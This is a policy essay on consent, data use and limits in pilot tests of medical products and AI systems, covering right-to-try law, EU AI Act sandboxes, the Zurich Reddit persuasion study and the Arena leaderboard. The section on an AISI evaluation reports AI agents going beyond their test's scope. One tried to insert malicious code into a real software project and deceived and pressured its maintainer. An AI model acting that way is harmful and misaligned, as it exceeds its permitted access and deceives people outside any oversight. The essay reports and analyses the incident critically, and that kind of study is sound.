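The FDA's rules require a consent form to explain the purpose, foreseeable risks, possible benefits and alternatives in language the patient can understand. A company or doctor does not have to send the form to the FDA unless the agency asks, according to FDA slides published by the Reagan-Udall Foundation. The ethics board is therefore the main outside check on the wording. In April 2026 the FDA issued a template, which should help doctors who have never written such a form.

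The same rules forbid any wording that makes patients give up, or appear to give up, their right to sue for negligence. Montana takes nearly the opposite approach. Its Department of Public Health and Human Services requires a treatment centre's patient agreement to include the full text of the state law on immunity from suit, along with the expected costs and the trial phase the treatment has reached. Patients learn before treatment that suing may be difficult, but the disclosure doesn't cover their hospital bills.

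The federal right-to-try law requires written informed consent but does not define what the patient must be told, and it lifts the FDA's consent and ethics rules. State medical law still sets some minimum standard for consent. Companies and doctors are liable only for serious misconduct, such as gross negligence or recklessness. These laws treat consent mainly as an exercise of the patient's freedom, so the patient also bears most of the risk.

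The FCA's approach is closer to consumer protection. In its 2015 plan, the regulator considered restricting tests to customers who had given informed consent, as in a clinical trial, but chose to settle disclosure and compensation case by case. That works reasonably well for a money transfer, because a firm can refund a lost £200, but it would be a poor model for testing a drug.

Article 61 of the EU's AI Act, in the amended text from Osborne Clarke, has the clearest rules on withdrawing from a test. Participants who withdraw must not suffer any detriment, and they can ask the company to delete their personal data immediately. The company must also tell them how to ask for a decision to be reversed or disregarded. The list of information it must give participants includes "possible inconvenience" but not the risk of harm. The Act's definition of informed consent covers everything relevant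 to the decision to take part, so a careful company would explain the risks anyway, but one that followed only this list might not.

Police can test a system without consent if asking for it would prevent the test. Neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the people in it, and their personal data must be deleted afterwards. If a police force tested face recognition on 20,000 commuters, a literal reading would bar officers from stopping anyone because of a match, even a correct one, so the system would have to run silently. This safeguard is strong on paper, but a commuter whom officers did stop would struggle to find out why, because the company registers such tests in a non-public section of the EU database.

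### Ticking the box in TEMPO

In TEMPO, the pilot in which Medicare pays for care that uses unauthorised devices, the FDA may choose not to enforce its rules on consent and ethics review. It decides this device by device, according to its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions*. The pilot's formal notice, *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025), gives two examples of what might make this appropriate: suitable cautions on the device's label, and records that the FDA asks the company to keep.

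Patients still have to consent, because the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, has its own requirement. According to CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*, clinics must get "enhanced consent" by telling patients that the device is in an FDA pilot and that certain data will go to the FDA.

The word "enhanced" overstates this. CMS's *Beneficiary Notices* offers clinics optional wording, which they can put into a page of terms and conditions with a checkbox. The wording includes what patients most need to know, that the device's effectiveness for this use "has not yet been evaluated by the FDA", but only near the end, after paragraphs on cost-sharing and claims data. It does not describe the device's risks or the alternatives to it, although CMS warns clinics that other laws may require them to tell patients more.

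The right to leave is also weaker than in Europe. Patients must wait until the 90th day to end the arrangement with the clinic or move to another clinic in the scheme. Presumably nobody can force them to use an app before then, but a person who learns in the first week that the FDA has not evaluated the device should be able to leave right away.

Developers ask for even less when they release previews of general-purpose models. The terms of service typically supply the product "as is", limit the developer's liability and treat use as acceptance. A user can leave at any moment, which is an advantage over most medical tests. But the terms bind only the person who accepted them. If a letting agent uses a preview to answer tenants' emails, the tenants have not agreed to any terms.

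### Why a signed form may not be enough

People in clinical trials often believe that the trial's purpose is to give them the best treatment for their own case. Researchers call this the therapeutic misconception. In a study published in 2004, Paul Appelbaum, Charles Lidz and Thomas Grisso interviewed 225 participants in 44 clinical trials. They found that 31% had mistaken beliefs about how far the trial would tailor treatment to them, 51% had unreasonable beliefs about how they would benefit, and 62% had at least one of these misunderstandings.

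The 51% figure is open to some doubt because the researchers had to judge what was unreasonable, and a sick person who insists that a drug will work may be expressing hope rather than estimating the odds. The 31% figure is harder to explain that way, because whether doctors will adjust a dose to suit a participant is a question of fact, and a trial's consent process is supposed to make the answer clear.

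Patients who get a drug through expanded access can make a different mistake. They are right to think of the drug as treatment, since that is its official purpose, but they would be wrong to assume that somebody has already shown that it works.

People probably make this kind of mistake more easily with AI products than with drugs. A drug trial has unfamiliar forms and a research nurse, while an AI preview usually looks just like the finished product. In Utah's prescription pilot, a patient answers some questions and collects the usual tablets from the usual pharmacy. Even a patient who read the whole consent form might not think of that as an experiment six months later.

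The other problem is that people with no alternative may not be free to refuse. But having only one good option does not by itself make consent invalid. A man with a burst appendix has little choice about surgery, yet surgeons rightly accept his consent. The worry is greater when the option is unproven and the person offering it gains if it is accepted.

Expanded access admits only patients who have no comparable treatment, and consent is least reliable when patients are this desperate. That is a good reason for the FDA and an ethics board to also review the plan. Federal right to try removes both reviews for patients who are just as desperate, so it relies more heavily on their consent.

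An applicant who declines to let an employer's experimental AI tool rank her CV may fear that the employer will hold it against her. Article 61 forbids that, but she would find it very hard to prove. An organisation can also remove the alternative to using the AI. In the hypothetical debt-advice pilot, people who refused the AI agent at first had to wait for a human adviser. After the charity's helpline closed, they had to go without advice, though the consent form could have stayed the same.

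ACCESS, the Medicare payment scheme that TEMPO works alongside, does better on this point. Patients who decline it keep all their ordinary Medicare benefits, and the sample wording for patients states this.

### The Reddit experiment

Some tests involve people who never get a consent form. On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted 1,783 AI-written comments there over about four months, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. They wanted to know how well AI can change people's minds.

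The accounts had invented identities. One claimed to be a rape victim, another a trauma counsellor, and another a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, according to a post by the forum's moderators described in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers also used a separate AI to guess users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts. Their instructions to it, quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, falsely stated that the users "have provided informed consent" and had agreed to donate their data.

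Users learned of the experiment only after it was over, when the researchers told the moderators, who told the forum in late April 2025. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's ban on AI-written comments, but argued that the topic was too important to leave unstudied and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. They said they had read every comment before posting it, to make sure it was not harmful.

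A university ethics committee had seen the plan in April 2024. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was good but not binding. According to Search Engine Journal, the moderators also say that the researchers later switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without going back to the committee. If so, the experiment had gone beyond what the committee reviewed, as a product test can.

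The university first gave the lead researcher a formal warning but defended the work. It told the moderators that the project had produced important insights, that "the risks (e.g. trauma etc.) are minimal", and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. Reddit then threatened legal action. The researchers decided not to publish, and the university promised to adopt stricter reviews and coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

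The university also said that the researchers were responsible because the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the study only afterwards. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that Zurich's data protection commissioner could not yet tell whether to investigate the university or individuals. A user who wanted to complain would have had the same difficulty, especially as the researchers remained anonymous.

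The risk to most users may well have been minimal, since arguing with strangers who may be lying is fairly normal on Reddit. The university was considering harm to individuals, but Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab on online communities at Cornell University, was more concerned about the forum itself. She asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots. Volunteers had spent years building that trust. The experiment also reached people who only read the threads, and they would not have been covered even if everyone who received an AI reply had signed a consent form.

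People read a comment differently if they know a machine wrote it, so the researchers had a point about disclosure. But studies of misinformation usually handle this by hiding the exact topic while still telling participants that they are in a study. The researchers could have recruited users who agreed that some replies over the next month might not be what they seemed. They could also have asked the moderators, who might have refused but say they are glad to help researchers who approach them first.

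OpenAI had used a less intrusive method, testing its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of posts from the same forum. This deceives nobody on the forum, but it can't show whether the person who wrote a post would have changed their mind.

### A laboratory test that reached strangers

The Zurich researchers deliberately involved people who had not agreed, while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did so by accident. In July 2026, AISI was measuring how well AI agents could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. To see the most the models could do, it had given them open internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards, which was common practice.

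According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took actions outside the test's scope in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real, publicly available software project. It deceived and pressured the person who maintained the project, and tried to deceive other people. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

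The actions ran from 25 to 28 July, when AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic and stopped every run within an hour. The institute then told GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to notify the users the agent had dealt with. The institute also contacted others who were affected. A follow-up in October, AISI (2026), described the targets as real people who were not involved in the evaluation.

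AISI could not have asked the project's maintainer for consent in advance, because nobody there knew the agent would find that project. Consent rules assume that the organiser of a test knows who will be in it, but when an agent has internet access, its choices partly determine who is involved, so a longer consent form would not have helped. AISI chose the right kind of remedies. It now plans to justify internet access each time rather than grant it by default, and to monitor these evaluations as they run.

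AISI deserves credit for its candour and for admitting that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. But it also wrote that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. The safety of a government test therefore depended partly on people who didn't know they were in it.

### What could replace individual consent?

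There is a reasonable case for doing some tests without individual consent. If an AI system is being tested to suggest how urgent an emergency call is, while the human dispatcher still decides, nobody can read a consent form to a caller whose husband has just collapsed. Asking for consent can also bias the results, because the people who agree may differ from those who don't. If every small software trial came with a consent form, people would soon agree to them all without reading.

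US drug and device rules are partly consistent with this argument. Since early 2024, ethics boards have been able to waive consent for an FDA-regulated study if the risk is minimal, the study could not practicably be done otherwise, and the waiver won't harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, researchers must tell participants afterwards. The emergency-call test might qualify if the dispatchers really made their own decisions. The Reddit experiment would have been much less likely to qualify, because it relied on deceiving people about rape and race and its organisers had not tried asking for consent.

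A risk is "minimal" if it is roughly no greater for each participant than the risks of daily life. Looking only at each person's risk can be misleading when an AI test is very large. If a preview has a one-in-100,000 chance of seriously harming each user, few people would worry about trying it, but with 50 million users it would seriously harm about 500 of them. An ethics board that considers only the individual risk would see no difference between a test on 1,000 people and one on the whole country.

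Notice is the easiest substitute for consent, and sometimes it is enough. ACCESS randomly assigns a small share of applicants to a control group, who cannot join for 12 months. They can't opt out of the group, but the clinic must tell them in a fixed text that the assignment is random and does not affect their coverage. ACCESS uses this group to test the payment scheme rather than any particular device. This seems fair because they keep the care they already had. Notice is a much weaker substitute when the test changes what happens to someone and they can't opt out.

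Accepting a website's terms of service is an even weaker form of consent. In 2012 Facebook altered what hundreds of thousands of users saw in their newsfeeds to find out whether it affected their moods. The published study treated their acceptance of the company's data policy as informed consent, though hardly anyone would have guessed when they joined that they were agreeing to such an experiment. After criticism in 2014, Facebook admitted that it had gone about the study in the wrong way, according to Swissinfo.

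Ethics review can help people who don't know about a test, but only if the reviewers have the power to stop it. The Zurich committee identified most of the problems a year in advance but could only make recommendations. Review may also be rare in this kind of work. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 study of research using Reddit data, which found that only 13.9% of the papers mentioned ethics review. Some researchers may have had a review and not mentioned it. The same article describes a paper that had ethical approval but was retracted by its researchers after complaints, including some from people with lived experience of its subject. University reviewers may not know what a community would object to, which is a good argument for also consulting its moderators, a patients' group or a trade union.

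Compensation suits financial losses and some injuries. It might also make companies more careful, because a test that harms strangers would cost them money. But it does little for lost trust, and right-to-try laws largely remove compensation. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that questions about liability remained open after the AISI incident and similar ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI found no harm to the project's maintainer, who still had to deal with an attack that began in a government laboratory.

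People can claim compensation only if they know that a test affected them. AISI could trace the people its agents had approached because it had full records of all 122 runs. If a company let an experimental agent send thousands of emails a day and deleted the logs after a week, it would then be unable to tell the recipients about the test.

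## Who gets the data from a test, and does it inform the approval decision?

Even well-recorded test data may not inform the approval decision. Under US right-to-try law, the FDA's review excludes most patient outcomes. Developers that preview AI models often get detailed data and use it for something other than the test, such as training their next model.

### Outcomes the FDA may not hold against a drug

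Section 561B(c) of the US drug law, which the Right to Try Act added in 2018, bars the FDA from using a right-to-try patient's outcome to delay a drug's review or hurt its chances of approval, with two exceptions. The FDA can use the outcome if the director of the relevant FDA centre, or someone more senior, finds that doing so is critical to determining the drug's safety, and the FDA must justify that finding to the company in writing. It can also use the outcome if the company asks it to.

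Congress was responding to companies' worry about how outcome data would be used, which Bodie lists among the reasons they gave for refusing to supply unapproved drugs. Patients who can't join a trial are often sicker than those who can, so a death from the disease may look like a death from the drug. However, FDA reviewers know this and can allow for it.

The rule also biases the evidence in the company's favour. Suppose two companies each supply a drug to 30 patients. Most of the first company's patients improve, so it asks the FDA to consider the results. Most of the second company's patients get steadily worse, so it stays silent. The FDA would then consider only the first company's results. The safety exception probably doesn't change this, because a drug that fails to work may not be unsafe.

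So far neither exception has mattered, according to the FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary*.

| Period | Drugs whose outcomes the FDA used to determine safety | Drugs whose makers asked the FDA to use the outcomes | Drugs whose outcomes the FDA did not use in a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 May 2018 to end of 2022 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 2023 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2024 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The last column adds up to 21, though a drug supplied in two periods may appear twice. The zeros don't prove that the law kept important evidence from the FDA, because some of these drugs may never have reached a review. No company asked for its outcomes to count, which is more telling. Either the results were unimpressive or, perhaps more likely, there were too few patients and records to be worth submitting.

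The yearly reports required by the Right to Try Act wouldn't have helped much anyway, because companies don't have to say whether anyone got better. The first reports were due on 31 March 2023, almost five years after the Act passed. In its *Annual Summary Reporting Requirements Under the Right to Try Act* (2022), the FDA estimated that the reporting would cost the whole industry about $5,300 a year, so it evidently expected very little of the reports. It also kept them separate from companies' ordinary trial reports, partly because section 561B(c) limits how the agency can use the outcomes.

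### When expanded access data count

No such restriction applies to expanded access, and its data have sometimes helped get a drug approved. *Expanded Access as a source of real-world data* (2020), by Tobias Polak, Joost van Rosmalen and Carin Uyl-de Groot, reviewed approval documents from the FDA and its European counterpart up to 2018 and found 39 approvals in which expanded access data helped show that a drug worked. In 13 of these the data were the main evidence of effectiveness, and in four they were the only evidence. Twelve of the 13 were for rare diseases, for which a large trial may be impossible.

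That is a small number of approvals over several decades, and the count doesn't show that the regulators were right to rely on the data. Without a comparison group, the evidence is convincing mainly when doctors already know what happens to untreated patients and the drug changes it dramatically. Uridine triacetate, an antidote to overdoses of a common chemotherapy drug, met that standard because nearly all of the 135 patients in its expanded access studies survived, whereas most earlier patients had died. Convalescent plasma did not meet it, because COVID-19 death rates were changing for many other reasons.

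### What the public gets to see

The FCA sees each sandbox firm's final report, but the public has mostly seen totals and selected examples. Outsiders could learn, for instance, that a savings tool had worked, but not whether it had worked for 50 people or 5,000.

On paper, Montana's rules require more. Each review board must publish a yearly summary with combined figures for serious adverse events and treatment outcomes. The Montana Department of Public Health and Human Services added the outcomes only in the final version of the rules. Treatment centres must also record the result they expect for each patient and the source of that expectation, which would let an inspector compare expected and actual results.

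Combined figures can hide a dangerous treatment, though. If a board oversees ten treatments with 50 patients each, and one seriously harms ten people while the others harm nobody, the summary could report ten harmed patients out of 500, or 2%, although the rate for the dangerous treatment is 20%. A board that serves several centres must separate outcomes by centre in its quarterly reports, but those go to the state and the centres' own quality programmes. The rules don't require boards to send any of this to the FDA, which would decide on approval.

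The EU's arrangements are more private than either. When a company leaves an AI sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on the results. Under the amended AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's text, assessors must take these reports "positively into account" and speed up their assessments to a reasonable extent. The Act has no matching instruction for reports of bad results, although authorities keep their ordinary powers to act on them. The public can read an exit report only if the company and the authority both agree, and even the European Commission needs the company's agreement to see one. But authorities must publish yearly reports on their sandboxes, or abstracts of those reports, covering incidents and lessons learnt.

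Only the Commission and the market surveillance authorities can see the EU database entry for a test outside a sandbox, unless the company chooses to make it public. A researcher could not use the database to find out which recruitment tools companies had tested on real applicants, or how many of those tools later went on sale.

### Reusing personal data in an EU sandbox

Article 59 of the AI Act lets a company in a sandbox develop, train and test an AI system on personal data that was collected for another purpose. The company doesn't need new consent from each person, as long as other laws don't forbid the use.

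The conditions are strict. The system must serve a substantial public interest in health, public safety, the environment, energy, transport, critical infrastructure or public services. The company must need the data to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, and anonymised or synthetic data must not be enough. It has to keep the data in an isolated environment, watch for high risks to the people concerned, and stop if necessary. It cannot share personal data created in the sandbox with anyone outside. The authority must publish a short summary of the project, except for sensitive police and border work.

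A company building a tool to detect lung cancer could therefore reuse 200,000 chest scans that hospitals took for ordinary care, if artificial scans weren't good enough. A company building a recruitment tool for private employers could not reuse old job applications this way, because hiring is not on the list.

Processing the data must not lead to any decision that affects the people they describe. The cancer tool could be trained on a patient's old scan, but the company could not rely on Article 59 to test the tool in that patient's treatment. That would be a real-world test, which has its own rules on consent.

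The company must delete the personal data when it leaves the sandbox or when the retention period ends. This protection is limited because Article 59 does not require the company to delete the model it trained on the data. Models can sometimes reproduce parts of their training data, and even one that can't will keep its commercial value. The company also doesn't have to keep its processing logs after it leaves the sandbox, unless other law requires it. If a patient complains two years later, the evidence of what happened to the scan may be gone.

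### What happens to prompts in a preview

Developers of general-purpose models mostly set their own terms for using people's prompts, within data protection law. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that leading AI companies use people's conversations for training. It draws on *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), which examined the privacy policies of six US chatbot developers. It is therefore not unusual for a preview to collect training data, but previews differ in whether users can tell who will receive it.

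The marketplace OpenRouter still offers models whose makers stay anonymous. OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026) lets these companies collect what users write and train on it, as long as the model's listing gives notice. According to OpenRouter, a business that builds an app on such a model also accepts these terms on behalf of its own customers. Those customers may never have heard of OpenRouter or the company that can collect their messages.

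Two listings show how much the terms can differ. In July 2025, the maker of OpenRouter's *Cypher Alpha* (2025) logged every prompt and answer and could use them to improve its products. The maker of Crouton Alpha, which appeared on OpenRouter's *Stealth* page in November 2026, is allowed to keep prompts but not to train on them. The later terms are better for users, but the general agreement still allows training, and users can't easily hold a company to a promise if they don't know its name.

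How Google may use prompts depends on whether the customer pays. Under the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), Google could use prompts from unpaid use to develop its products, and human reviewers could read them after Google had disconnected them from the user's account. Google did not use paid customers' prompts to improve its products. It has since replaced that version of the terms, but ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, describes the same division on its *Gemini API Terms of Service* page.

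| Service | Who receives the prompts | Can the developer use them to improve its models? |
|---|---|---|
| Cypher Alpha, July 2025 | An anonymous developer | Yes |
| Crouton Alpha, November 2026 | An anonymous developer | Not for training |
| Google's developer service, unpaid | Google, including human reviewers | Yes |
| Google's developer service, paid | Google | No |

Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* also limit customers to evaluation and testing, and forbid commercial use, unless Google permits otherwise. But the same document exempts a list of preview models, including Gemini 3 Flash, when customers use them through Google's main platform for businesses. The "preview" label doesn't limit that use to testing, so it doesn't separate a test from a deployment.

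Developers also need logs to investigate harmful answers, so keeping prompts isn't always bad for users. But developers can train models on the same logs, and users usually can't tell how their logs were used.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

The best evidence of what developers gain from test data comes from Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing AI models that is now called Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million comparisons from the site, involving 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete there.

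"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper about the Chatbot Arena site, reports that Meta tested 27 private versions of its models there before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, or 43 including those on the site's separate leaderboard for images. Google tested ten. A developer could look at the scores, publish the best version and keep the rest secret. One of Meta's versions then appeared in second place on the public leaderboard.

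Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Arena estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses, and every estimate contains some luck. If a developer tests 27 equally good versions, each scored with a typical error of six points, and only the highest score is made public, that score will be about 12 points too high on average.

The researchers tried this on the real site by submitting the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

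Arena disputed much of this. It correctly pointed out that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error, but a developer can exploit that margin by submitting many versions. Arena also said that its policy on private tests had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use them, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models.

The two sides disagreed most about the size of the effect. The paper reports its simulated gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena's analysis put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply that Arena's side circulated, explains that much of the gap arose because the simulation mixed luck with real differences between versions. Arena approves of developers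 using votes to find a version that really is better.

Arena is probably right that luck alone adds closer to 10 points than 100. Its defence of choosing the better version is weaker, because "better" means more popular with the people who vote on Arena.

### Who received the votes and questions

Private tests also gave developers data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data on the site and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. Arena objected that an early figure of 8.8% for open models left many of them out. The published paper counts models with downloadable weights separately from fully open-source ones, and the two groups together received 38.6%. That is close to Arena's own figure of 40.9%, but the shares of individual companies are still very unequal.

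A developer could collect a larger share of prompts by submitting more versions. Cohere's share rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it went from one version to three. These prompts were useful partly because people repeat questions, which helped developers anticipate later tests. About 7% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025.

To see how useful the data were, the researchers trained three copies of a small model on different amounts of Arena data and compared each with a Llama model from Meta.

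| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against the Llama model on 500 hard Arena questions | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena replied that an AI judge had scored the 500 questions, so the result doesn't prove that a model would climb the real leaderboard. That is a fair objection, although scores on these questions usually track the leaderboard closely. The last column is at least as important, because the extra data made the model much better at Arena's questions but no better at general knowledge.

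### What has changed on Arena

Arena has since adopted some of the researchers' suggestions. Under its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, it keeps a public list of retired models. If a model was anonymous during testing, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. A developer that wants a score published before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release.

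Arena did not adopt the two strongest suggestions, which were to publish every private score and to cap the number of private versions, for example at three at a time. Developers can still test as many versions as Arena's systems can handle, and Arena still gives them the results privately.

Arena still shares conversations with developers to help them improve their models. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an earlier version of the rules, limited the samples from a private test to 20% of the votes, but the 2026 policy gives no percentage. Arena removes personal details before sharing this data, but a developer that runs its own model on the site has to receive each question to answer it. Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026) warns that these developers may not have to keep the questions confidential and may use them to improve their products.

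### Why a developer gains even if the regulator learns nothing

Both Arena and the developers benefit from this exchange. Arena earns money by selling evaluations to AI companies, according to its *FAQ*. LMArena, as the site was then called, praised pre-release testing because it can "help models optimize for millions of real people's preferences". Users get free access to new models, which many probably consider a fair trade. But no regulator takes part, and nobody has to base a decision on the results.

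Another 1,000 conversations can make an AI model better, or at least more popular, even if the test has no comparison group and the model is free. A drug company that already has the evidence it needs for approval gains little from a longer test, because treating more patients doesn't improve the drug's formula and the company can't sell the drug at a profit during the test.

In the hypothetical debt-advice pilot, the users' records were of little help to the regulator once the comparison group had gone. The company could still use them to learn which repayment offers creditors accept and to train its next agent. It would therefore have a good reason to request a fifth renewal even if the regulator had nothing left to learn from it.

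## What limits keep a test from becoming a deployment?

The company in the debt-advice example wanted a fifth renewal for its own reasons, but it could also have made an honest argument for one. Rare harms only appear when many people are using the model, so the organisers of almost any test can say they need more users. Good limits allow for that argument but still end the test.

### How many users does a test need?

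If a product seriously harms each user with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing at least one case among n users is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This reaches 95% when n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). Because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small risks, n is about 3/p. A test therefore needs about 3,000 users to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects one user in 1,000, and about 30,000 for a harm that affects one in 10,000.

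The formula can also be used in reverse, to find how much risk is still possible after a test in which no one was harmed. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addresses surgeons who report operations without a complication. If none of n patients is harmed, the true risk could still be as high as 3/n (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). So if none of 3,000 users is harmed, the test can't rule out harm to about 1,000 in a million, though the product may be far safer.

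All this applies only to harms that someone can recognise as caused by the product. Suppose 1% of people in debt lose their homes in a given year, and using an AI agent raises that to 1.1%, or one extra case per 1,000 users. A test of any size would need a comparison group to detect that increase, and it would need about 163,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of doing so.

The formula is even less reliable for AI because users are not independent. They all get the same model, so a fault in how it reads one bank's statements could affect all of that bank's customers and nobody else. Suppose 3,000 users come from 30 branches of a charity, 100 from each, and people at the same branch tend to have similar problems. If the correlation within each branch is 0.05, the 3,000 users provide about as much information as 500 independent ones (3,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.05)). The upper limit on the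 risk then rises from one in 1,000 to about one in 170.

Misuse isn't random either, because someone who wants the debt agent to pay a fake creditor will keep trying until a trick works, and may then tell others. A clean record among 3,000 honest volunteers provides almost no evidence about that risk, so a test also needs people whose job is to attack the system.

Each update partly restarts the count. If 3,000 people use the agent once each, split evenly across six versions, the latest version has had only 500 users. Earlier evidence should mostly carry over when a change is small. For medical AI, the MHRA recommends guidance on plans that specify in advance which changes a company may make to a device.

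### How the usual limits work, and how they fail

A cap on users works best when the number comes from a calculation like the one above. In July 2026, US regulators let Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, charge for rides in cars without steering wheels, but capped the exemption at 2,500 cars a year (Popa, 2026, *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides*). The FCA's restricted authorisations can also cap the number of customers. A cap fails if the people in charge can raise it without new evidence, as they did when the plasma programme passed its planned 5,000 patients. It also fails if it counts the wrong thing, as TEMPO does by limiting the number of manufacturers but not patients.

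An end date helps only if the test stops unless someone extends it. Article 60 of the EU AI Act, for example, allows six months of testing and one extension. Where extensions are routine, officials may end up checking only that the forms are complete. They would do better to ask how many more users are needed to answer the questions left open by the previous period.

Eligibility rules can put the early risk on people who understand it. *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica* (Hall, 2026) reports that Zoox's service in the city started with employees in November 2026, with a public waitlist to follow. But employees don't represent the public well, because they know what the car is likely to do and may forgive its mistakes. Eligibility rules also don't protect people outside the car, such as cyclists, who never agreed to take part in the test.

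When more people want a product than the test can include, a lottery is a fair way to choose, and those who miss out become the comparison group. ACCESS and the STOMP trial assigned people at random. Gustafson and colleagues suggest a cluster crossover trial for hospitals with little research capacity, in which whole hospitals take turns using a treatment and doing without it. Comparison groups tend to break down when a product becomes popular, because withholding it starts to feel cruel. Promising the comparison group access on a fixed date if the product passes helps keep the group in place.

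A ban on charging works less well against a rich AI company, which can afford to give its product away for years in return for training data and loyal users. Limiting what such a company may do with the data is probably more effective than limiting the price.

A public register lets a journalist or a rival notice that a test planned for six months is in its third year, but it doesn't stop the test by itself. For them to notice, the entry must include the original plan and the company must be required to post its results, including bad ones.

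A stopping rule specifies a result that ends the test and a person who must act on it. The MHRA's report on the Airlock says thresholds should be both clinically meaningful and statistically detectable, which rules out many that sound strict. A rule to stop if serious errors exceed one in 1,000 is of little use in a test with 200 users, because a single error would already put the observed rate at one in 200. A simple count, such as stopping at the third serious error, is easier to apply and leaves less room for dispute.

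The most important limit is that someone other than the developer decides, when the test ends, whether to approve the model. *Certified Safe* gives this decision to a regulator. This limit can still fail if the regulator's silence counts as approval, or if the official deciding has spent a year helping the company. It can also fail if refusing approval would hurt too many people, which is another reason to cap the number of people in the test.

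### California's permits for driverless cars

California's system has most of these limits but no comparison group. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing and deploying driverless cars, and adopted much stricter rules on 28 April 2026.

The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines testing as driving by the company's own people or contractors to assess, demonstrate and validate the system. Its companion, *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, treats any driving on public roads outside an authorised testing programme as deployment. Ordinary cars that will carry no driver go through three stages.

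| Permit | What the company needs first | Main limits | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Trials under controlled conditions, a safety case and $5 million in cover for damages | No fares; a trained test driver in the seat | Two years, renewable on application |
| Driverless testing | 50,000 test miles with a driver and an updated safety case | No fares; approved places and conditions only | Two years, renewable on application |
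| Deployment | 50,000 driverless test miles, and enough testing to satisfy the DMV that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" | Fresh approval for seven kinds of change | No end date |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. The DMV judges what is safe enough, and the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out that the rules don't define "unreasonable risk". A robotaxi company also needs permits from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry passengers and to charge them.

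The permit stages hold companies back. Quartz (2026) reported that in July 2026 Zoox was still giving free rides in California because it lacked deployment permits from both agencies. In autumn 2026 the California DMV's public register (2026) listed 26 companies that could test with a driver, six that could test without one, and four that could deploy, which by then included Zoox.

Waymo took about four years to move from free rides with a safety driver to paid driverless rides. In 2019 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) let it carry passengers for free with a safety driver, and the first riders were employees and guests, Andrew Hawkins reported. In 2022 it got permission to charge for rides with a safety driver (Hawkins, *Waymo to start charging money for its robotaxi rides in San Francisco*). It had driven more than 13 million test miles and obtained seven approvals before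 it could charge for driverless rides in 2023, according to CBT News. In August 2026 the CPUC cleared it to expand to Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*).

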